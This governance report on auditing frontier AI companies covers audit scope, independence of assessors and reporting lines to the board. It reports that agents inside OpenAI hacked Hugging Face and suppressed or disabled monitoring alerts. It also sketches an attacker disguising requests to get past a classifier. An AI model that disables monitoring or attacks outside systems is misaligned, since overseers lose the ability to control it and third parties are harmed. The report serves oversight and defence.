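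Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan an intrusion but answer questions in separate chats about a software flaw, a type of network and a login system. Each answer looks harmless, but together they could amount to a plan. At an AI developer, one agent may call on several others and alter the code they depend on, so testing each agent alone may not reveal what the group will do. Judging a company by one part can also make it look worse than it is. A model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, so one bad test result doesn't by itself show that the company is unsafe.

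Finally, a developer may protect its product much better than its secrets. It might verify every customer's identity, limit their requests and watch for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded research server. Anyone who stole the weights could bypass those defences. Brundage and colleagues call this boundary mismatch, and report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An internal agent with access to the research servers also bypasses the defences that customers face, so an audit of those defences would reveal little about what the agent, or someone who hijacked it, could take.

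Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. They base this on how developers work, because hardly any frontier AI audits exist yet that could show whether narrower ones mislead. The argument is still persuasive, because a narrower audit could mislead under ordinary conditions: several models, frequent changes and more than one way to access the models. Examining everything would be very expensive, but a company that can't afford it can still list all its systems and state which ones the assessor left out and why.

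### Whose standard to apply

The criteria chosen for an assessment can determine its result before the assessor begins. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which tests whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which tests whether the framework and the way staff apply it are good enough for the risk.

Judging a company against its own framework is practical because the criteria already exist (12 companies had published frameworks by May 2025) and managers can hardly complain that the standard is unfair. But, as with the Illinois audit, a developer can pass by promising little. Kwon and Casper find a similar weakness in the law, which lets companies set some of their own thresholds. For example, California's SB 53 covers models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company but does not define the word. Homewood and colleagues report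 that some developers define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have released, so one company's carelessness could lower the standard for others.

Outside standards would remove much of this freedom, but their quality is uneven. For access control, logging and incident response, an assessor can draw on established frameworks such as the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards agency. It is much harder to find a standard for judging whether a capability test was demanding enough or a classifier blocks enough. Brundage and colleagues found that no criteria for frontier AI audits were universally accepted or detailed enough. They cite AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, for its rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and an evaluator's freedom to choose methods. Those rules make an evaluator more trustworthy but don't define what a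 good control is.

A more detailed public standard would not solve everything, because it would be easier to game. Developers can tune a model to a test they know in advance.

Brundage and colleagues prefer that an auditor combine criteria from law, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments, with experts writing extra criteria where these are insufficient. The auditor could then record the source of each criterion and report separately on whether the company kept its commitments and whether those commitments were good enough.

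This approach depends heavily on assessors' judgement of what is adequate. Two competent assessors may disagree, and a company could hire whichever it expects to be more lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering evaluation plans before anyone sees the results. If an assessor also registers the criteria for adequacy in advance, neither she nor the company can adjust them later to fit the findings.

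The mixed approach is the best of the three for a report on catastrophic risk. A board that learns only that staff kept a weak promise may become overconfident. Even a debatable judgement on adequacy at least gives directors something to question.

### The case for one company-wide argument

Well-written claims can still leave gaps between them. The security team may assume that the model refuses dangerous requests, while the model team assumes that security staff will catch any that it doesn't refuse. Each team can produce good evidence for its own claim without anyone testing its assumption about the other.

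Brundage and colleagues suggest research towards an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine evidence from across a company. Safety cases usually concern a single system. A company-wide version could start from the claim that the company's activities pose an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, then divide that claim into narrower ones by risk, by route to harm and by control, until evidence directly supports each of the narrowest claims.

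*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) presents a frontier AI safety case as a diagram that runs from a top-level goal through subgoals to the supporting evidence. The paper says that earlier work on alignment safety cases offers a valuable way to think about deployment risks, but argues that a safety case needs attention throughout a system's life.

The main benefit of such a structure is that it makes missing evidence easier to see. People may miss an unsupported claim in a pile of separate reports, but a single argument shows it as a branch with no evidence under it. When an engineer changes a filter, staff can also trace which conclusions depended on the old version.

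Managers who write a safety case have a strong incentive to make it persuasive, and a tidy diagram can make a weak inference look as solid as a strong one. A safety case therefore shouldn't count as assurance until an independent assessor has tried to find its flaws. A company-wide safety case is still a research goal, so the first developers to try it will have to improvise. It is still worth attempting, because drafting even a rough outline would force managers to write down assumptions that they might otherwise never discuss.

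### A worked example: misuse for a major cyberattack

Internal auditors have an established method for deciding which parts of a company to examine. Gomez and colleagues illustrate it with the risk that outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack:

1. Auditors rank the company's risks by likelihood and impact.
2. For each major risk, they map the risk pathways, which are the routes by which it could lead to harm.
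3. They mark the points on each pathway where a control could prevent or limit the harm. These points are candidates for audit.
4. They add them to the audit universe, an inventory of everything in the company that they could audit. The chief audit executive uses it to propose a plan to the board.

One control can protect against several risks. For example, the same incident response team might handle both cyber misuse and a stolen password.

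Larch, an invented developer, sells a model called Larch 3 through a chat product and through an API, which lets customers' software send requests directly. It gives selected security firms a version with looser filters. Its engineers already use an unreleased successor, Larch 4, which has no output classifier.

An attacker who wants to disable hospital computers across a region opens an account under a false name, or steals a login from a security firm or a Larch engineer. The model can find and exploit software flaws that the attacker couldn't have found alone. The attacker disguises the requests to get them past the classifier, works for several days without anyone at Larch noticing, and finishes before the response team cuts off access. The attack is possible only because Larch decided to put the model into use.

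Larch's management makes one claim for each control point on this pathway, all covering January to June.

| Control point | Level | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Model | Before any version of Larch 3 or Larch 4 went into use, inside or outside the company, Larch tested its cyber abilities with the safeguards off. The tests missed no ability that would have required stronger safeguards. |
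| Output classifier | Model | On every route open to customers, the classifier blocked at least 99 percent of the cyber requests that Larch prohibits on that route, including disguised ones. |
| Misuse monitoring | System | Monitoring flagged at least 90 percent of serious attempts to misuse Larch 3 or Larch 4 for cyberattacks, including attempts spread over several chats or accounts. A trained person reviewed every flag within an hour. |
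| Incident response | System | In every confirmed case, staff cut off the attacker's access within four hours and preserved full records of the sessions for at least 90 days. |
| Deployment decision | Governance | No version went into use, inside or outside the company, until the safety committee had seen the evidence on the other four controls and approved the version in writing. The committee approved none with a serious unresolved failure. |

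The percentages and time limits are illustrative. Larch promises only "robust" filtering and a "prompt" response in its safety framework, so the assessor and outside cyber specialists set the figures before testing began. If Larch had set them, it could have chosen figures it already met. The requirement to preserve records comes from a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, in which a company's normal deletion schedule had destroyed conversation data before investigators could use it.

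To guard against portfolio blindness, the claims about evaluation, monitoring and deployment cover Larch 4 as well as the product on sale. The classifier claim can't cover Larch 4, because it has no classifier. A director who reads the claims together can see that an attacker with an engineer's login would face only monitoring and incident response. The director can then ask whether the committee knew this when it approved internal use.

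None of these claims covers theft of the weights. Gomez and colleagues' sample risk register gives weight theft by a state the same rating as catastrophic cyber misuse. Weight theft needs its own pathway and claims, and a report on Larch that left them out would not cover the whole company.

Auditing also takes time. Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan allots 100 days to cyber capability evaluation in the first quarter, 100 days to the classifier in the second and 80 days to incident response in the third. On that timetable, Larch's board would wait most of a year for findings on three of the five controls, and by then the company might have replaced the model the auditors examined first. The board should therefore ask for the date and model version behind each finding.

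## Make the assessors independent

Larch's assessor helped to set the figures that its controls must meet, and she will also report whether the controls met them. Suppose Larch's managers chose her, pay her, read her draft and will decide next spring whether to hire her again. Even if nobody pressures her, her findings could lean towards the answer she knows the managers hope for, because many will rest on judgement calls that could reasonably go either way.

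A director can't see into an assessor's conscience but can read her contract. Most of what matters comes down to six questions:

- Who chooses the assessor, and who can decline to renew her contract?
- Who pays her, and does she get anything else of value?
- Who sets the scope, and can the company narrow it after work starts?
- Who controls her access to models, records and staff?
- Who can edit, delay or block what she publishes?
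- Will she have to judge work that she or her employer did earlier?

### How a company can influence an assessor it doesn't pay

An assessor can be independent in one respect but not in another. METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they bill for use. It is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Developers therefore have little financial influence over METR, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

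Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, felt this pressure when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this concern, which a list of payments would not have revealed, affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

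Control over publication can matter even if the company never uses it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

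Even government evaluators have trouble getting the access they need. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak, but outsiders could not verify this.

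Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret from the company. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a testing method in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Self-review is easier to overlook because it often begins as helpful advice. METR, for example, has advised developers on their safety policies. If it later judged whether one of those policies was adequate, it would partly be reviewing its own work, so a different assessor should make that judgment.

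### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced internal audit

A company can employ its own internal auditors, pay an outside firm to do all the auditing, or keep a core internal team that brings in outside specialists, which auditors call co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues treat this choice as one of the main decisions in designing an internal audit function. The table compares typical arrangements.

| Question | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
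|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The board appoints the chief audit executive, who hires staff | The same, and she also picks the specialists | The board or, less safely, management picks a firm |
| Who pays? | The company, through salaries and often shares | The company, through salaries and fees | The company, through fees the firm hopes to renew |
| Who sets the scope? | She proposes a plan and the board approves it | The same, with a contract for each specialist | The contract, which may be hard to widen midway |
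| How good is access? | Broad and continuous | Broad for staff, limited by project for specialists | Limited to what the contract allows |
| Who controls the report? | She does, but it seldom leaves the company | The same | The firm controls its opinion and the company usually controls its release |
| Where does self-review arise? | Auditors who used to work on the teams they check | Specialists who helped build a control | Firms that also sell the company advice |
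| How good is the expertise? | Strong on the company, often weak on AI | Strong on both if the specialists are good | Broad experience of audit, often little of frontier AI |
| How secure is it? | Few people see secrets | A few more do | Outsiders hold sensitive material and may also work for rivals |

In-house auditors know which meetings matter and which database nobody maintains. But they depend on one employer for their salary, career and perhaps much of their wealth. NDTV reported in November 2026 that Anthropic planned to list on the stock market that month. An auditor with shares in a company about to list could lose a lot of money by writing up a serious finding. The board can reduce this conflict by paying internal auditors in cash.

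An outside firm can drop a client more easily than an employee can leave a job, but a firm that earns much of its income from one developer would also find it hard to drop that developer.

Co-sourcing seems the best fit for a frontier developer. At Larch, permanent staff could check whether the safety committee approved each internal use of a model, while hired specialists attacked the classifier. The chief audit executive would choose specialists who had not helped to build it and sign the conclusion. The company still pays for an opinion about itself under all three arrangements, so a board that wants regulators to rely on the result also needs an external assessor.

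### The Gujarat trial

Few experiments have tested whether auditors report differently when someone other than the company they audit selects and pays them. The best is a trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They took 473 plants and placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The rest carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

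1. Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old rules had led ordinary firms to report falsely, and that Gujarat didn't need to find more honest firms.

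Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator could punish them and now saw more accurate figures.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can determine what they report, but some of it won't carry over to AI. Engineers could check an audit in Gujarat by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers and assessors. Random assignment would therefore change less, and an assessor who moved between companies would learn the secrets of direct competitors. The researchers also tested the four changes largely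 as a package, so a developer that adopted only central payment could not expect the full effect.

The starting point also differs, because Gujarat's plants were buying cheap paperwork, while the best-known AI evaluators have reputations to protect and sometimes criticise the companies they assess. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said publicly that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In AI, falsified results are probably a smaller danger than assessors never seeing the worst problem.

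### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal material. Sam Altman quickly made a similar pledge for OpenAI and said evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

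On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

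Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has collected many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
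| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

All four will look at alignment or at safeguards during training and internal use, which outside checks had largely left out. Apollo has committed to testing four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove these claims, and OpenAI deserves credit for letting an outsider test them.

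The scope is still narrow for a company-wide opinion. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the Larch example, they would cover some of the capability tests and monitoring but not the committee that decides whether to deploy. Transluce may come closest to covering that decision in its second period, when OpenAI intends to share how test results inform releases.

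Goodfire's role also differs from the rest because it will help OpenAI debug its training, so it couldn't later give an independent opinion on the result. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a board should want to know about a possible sale before relying on an assessor.

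### Staff contacts, attestation and redaction

An embedded assessor has an advantage over a visiting one only if she can hear things nobody planned to tell her. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have real permission to speak to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

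In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, worried engineers who are not on the approved list now have to notify the company before telling an assessor anything important, and some will decide to keep quiet.

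Apollo also can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and a formal statement is more reliable than an informal remark.

Asking a company to attest to its own misconduct works badly when the assessor has no honest record of what happened. Suppose an engineer at Larch, an AI company, tells the assessor that staff used the model Larch 4 for a week before the safety committee approved it, and that someone then backdated the approval form. The form looks normal, so if the assessor can't get the usage logs, she has to ask Larch to attest that it broke its own rule. She should therefore secure access to the logs before she interviews anyone.

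Apollo's terms on redaction are better than those METR had in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo couldn't tell readers how that affects its conclusions, because it would never have seen the information.

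Critics mostly accept that the projects are worthwhile but deny that they fulfil Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why, given what Altman had pledged, and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz reports that all three dismissed researchers consider the programme a retreat from that pledge.

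OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and have a process for obtaining statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

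OpenAI has a fair point about standards, and a company can't give every visitor free access to its code. But Altman specifically drew a comparison with employees, and an employee who couldn't read Slack or speak freely to most colleagues would struggle to do her job. A director should treat these agreements as four useful research projects and ask who is checking the rest of the company.

### Six days at OpenAI

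The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how much time and access an assessor needs. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how its agents had behaved and limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covered the events before and after the attack.

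Wijk and colleagues took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

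The extra visits let the investigators correct a mistake. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they might have published a wrong account of how the agents organised themselves.

Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI analysis was probably the only way to cover so much material, but it made the investigators depend on a tool with some of the same weaknesses as the systems they were investigating. A longer visit would have let them check more of the agents' work by hand.

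OpenAI could redact anything non-public from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. It limited the public version to thirty verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, but let the investigators paraphrase others. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. One reader who commented on the report on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, compelled by law if necessary.

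In October METR proposed a much fuller alignment assessment, which would survey how a developer's models might be misaligned and identify the worst plausible outcomes. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted outside experimenters to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. The November agreement instead covers one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had outlined. METR can choose what to look for within that run, which is an improvement on an investigation of seven questions fixed in advance.

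### What Anthropic has put in place

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access by mid-October. The team has six people. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company, because large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

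Krell is right about the team's size, and Apollo will have the same number of people at OpenAI for a narrower task. But broad access still lets a small team follow a lead into a part of the company that nobody thought to include in the contract.

METR's other work at Anthropic shows how much the terms varied within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

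METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more access. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

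Readers can't check that estimate. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and listed what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is plausible, but it would justify hiding almost anything about fast progress from the public, and it doesn't justify withholding such information from a regulator that can keep the details confidential.

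Midway through METR's review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company that can withdraw a question during a review can avoid an unwelcome finding without having to redact anything.

METR still disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. McCandlish says the acceleration work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The test of employee-level access will therefore be what the six embedded researchers publish, and on what terms.

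### Remedies

A board can secure much of an assessor's independence by contract. Its committee, not management, should choose the assessor, agree a term of several years and approve any change of scope. The contract should give the assessor the right to disclose every refusal of access, and every redaction that affects her conclusions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring and paying its financial auditor.

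Contracts don't solve the problem of funding assessors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donations let METR avoid charging fees, but donors may not want to fund yearly audits of several very rich companies. Developers could instead pay into a common pool in proportion to their revenue, and the pool could pay assessors a fixed fee. If the developers' planned standards body ran the pool, the companies would jointly hold the power over assessors that each now holds alone. The pool would also have to guarantee assessors access, since a developer can influence an assessor more by controlling access than by paying fees.

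Random assignment is harder with so few assessors. A lottery could easily pick one with the wrong skills or a conflict of interest. The administrators could first rule out unsuitable candidates and then draw from the rest. They might do better to start with repeat measurements like Gujarat's, with a second assessor rerunning a random tenth of the first one's tests without knowing the first one's results. This would work for classifier tests and approval records, but much less well for judgements about a model's intentions.

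Cooling-off periods reduce the conflicts of interest that arise when staff move between developers and assessors. While METR was assessing Anthropic, one team member had been discussing a job there and received an offer, which they declined. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the work, as Bot Mutiny reports. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A similar one-year rule would suit AI assessors, and it should apply in both directions, so that people who leave a developer can't immediately assess their old team's safeguards. A much longer ban would shrink the pool of qualified assessors, because much of the expertise comes from the developers. Miles Brundage, for example, led policy research and AGI readiness at OpenAI before launching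 the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026.

Accreditation could keep out assessors who are incompetent or careless with secrets, and California's new validation process may do some of this. But Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. For now, it would be safer to accredit assessors on how they handle conflicts of interest, protect confidential material and record their reasoning than on which tests they choose.

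Someone also has to check the assessors' work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, oversees financial auditors. Fees on listed companies and brokers provide most of its funding. Its inspectors select completed audits and check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion. They still find many poor audits, but auditors who expect an inspector to read their files have a reason to do the work properly.

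An inspectorate for AI would be especially useful where the public can't see the evidence. Its staff could read what Anthropic redacted from METR's report and say whether it supported the estimate, without publishing any of it. They could also ask why a planned check was dropped. A voluntary body could do this only while the companies gave it access, so the inspectorate would need legal powers to inspect the files of both assessors and developers.

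## Set the reporting lines to the board and the regulator

Larch's board can hire an independent assessor and guarantee her access, but still never hear what she found. Her findings, like those of Larch's own engineers, reach the directors through people who have reasons to shorten them, wait for better data, or fix the problem before mentioning it. Most of these reasons are respectable and therefore hard to argue with.

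### How a finding changes on the way up

Suppose a Larch engineer stages 40 attacks to test the misuse monitoring on Larch 3, and the monitor flags 26, or 65 percent. Management claims it flags at least 90 percent. In her report, the engineer describes the 14 attacks that got through and notes that most used several accounts at once.

Her team leader doubts that the attacks were realistic and asks for a second run, which takes three weeks. The head of safety then writes that detection "fell below target on one test set". The chief risk officer lists this with eleven other items and rates monitoring amber. The chief executive has forty minutes with the board, so he writes "monitoring improvements under way" on his slide.

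Nobody in this chain has lied, but the directors can't tell from the slide that Larch might miss about a third of serious attacks. They also can't tell that the safety committee is about to approve wider internal use of Larch 4, which has no output classifier and so depends heavily on monitoring. The simplest remedy is to attach the engineer's own page, with the number, the claim it contradicts and the decision it affects, to every summary of it.

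A warning can also disappear before anyone sees it. Associated Press reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed to an early October 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An engineer who receives no alerts has nothing to report, and the board will probably take the silence as good news. Larch should therefore keep its alert logs where its agents can't change them, and tell directors both what monitoring caught and when it was down.

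### What Delaware judges ask of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware companies. If shareholders accused their directors of ignoring a danger, Delaware judges would apply a line of cases that began with a shareholder suit over Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referrals. In 1996 the judge who approved a settlement of the suit wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court later adopted the test, under which directors breach their duty if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or set one up and knowingly ignore it.

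For years before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders almost never won with this argument. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company's tests and outside inspectors had found contamination problems well before the recall, and managers knew. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for it on the agenda and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The board's minutes included some favourable news about food safety but none of the alarming reports.

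The Delaware Supreme Court let the case against Blue Bell's directors proceed, even though they argued that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court reasoned that safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that general discussion of operations did not replace a system for bringing safety problems to the board.

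The Boeing decision of September 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety and that the full board did not discuss it regularly. Management's reports dealt mainly with production and business performance. Employees' safety complaints went to managers and internal review groups and had no established route to the directors. After the first crash, the directors relied on the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The Court of Chancery held that occasional reports made at management's discretion did not amount to a board-level safety system. Boeing's insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

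Both courts were deciding whether a lawsuit could go ahead, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true without testing them at trial. Plaintiffs must also show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to treat a failure to foresee business risk as a failure to watch for illegal conduct. An AI developer's lawyers could once have argued that catastrophic risk counted as business risk. That argument is weaker now that several states regulate such risk, and it is hard to think of anything more critical to Anthropic's or OpenAI's business than whether its models are safe to use.

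A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers, who must report serious warning signs upwards. A head of safety who changes "65 percent" to "below target" in a report to the board could be breaching that duty.

Some lawyers respond to such cases by keeping minutes short. This could easily backfire, because in *Marchand* the absence of safety discussions from the minutes counted against the directors. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records before suing have mostly been limited to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. An undocumented discussion of safety will therefore do little to protect a director.

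The legal standard is still very low. A board could probably meet it with a committee that gets regular safety reports from managers and accepts them without checking.

### A reporting line that would work

In an audit charter, the board sets out what internal audit may examine and whom it reports to. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require a charter approved by the board. Larch's charter should explicitly name catastrophic-risk controls and internal deployment, because an audit team with a general mandate could spend several years on payroll, cloud contracts and preparations for a stock market listing. It should also let auditors read logs and question staff without needing permission from the managers concerned.

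The board, not management, should appoint the chief audit executive, set her pay and approve any dismissal. She can still belong to the finance department for practical matters such as office space and holidays. But the chief financial officer should not decide her bonus, because the CFO's forecasts depend on models being released on time.

She should meet the board committee without managers present at every regular meeting, whether or not she has anything to say. If she has to request a private session, the chief executive will know from the request that something is wrong, so she may put off asking. The head of safety and the outside assessor should each get a private session too, since they may disagree with her.

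Board papers should record disagreements. If an engineer thinks monitoring is too weak and her manager disagrees, the papers should give both views in their own words, name who decided, and state what evidence would change the decision. Sharma (2026) proposes a similar rule for overrides in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The company must record who authorised an override, and why, before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". Sharma, who sits on international committees on AI standards, wrote for investors, but the rule suits directors just as well.

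Regular meetings are too slow for some findings. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a committee that meets quarterly would almost certainly have heard about it afterwards. Larch could set triggers like these:

| What has happened | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suspects that a model has left its authorised environment or entered an outside system | Committee chair, chief audit executive and chief executive, all at once | 24 hours |
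| A control falls short of the level management claimed | Committee chair and chief audit executive | 5 working days, and before any release that relies on the control |
| A manager wants to override the safety committee | Whole board committee | Before the override takes effect |
| Larch refuses an assessor access or narrows her scope | Committee chair | 2 working days |
| The repair of a serious weakness is 30 days late | Whole board committee | Next meeting |

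The deadlines are illustrative. It matters more that the first one runs from when someone suspects a problem, because confirming the problem can take days and managers have some control over how long. The second trigger would have sent the engineer's 65 percent to the committee chair within a week, before the second run had finished, and her team leader could still have attached his doubts.

Directors who get urgent calls about false alarms will start to ignore them, and engineers may hesitate to voice a suspicion that goes straight to the board. Larch could limit the first problem by having the chief audit executive sort the notices, as long as she can't delete any and the committee sees the full list each quarter.

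The company must also be able to afford a delay if directors receive bad news. Sharma suggests that, before a board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should model which computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay, what the company would owe customers, and what would happen to cash and pay. If a pause would cause a financial crisis, directors have a strong motive not to ask questions that could lead to a pause.

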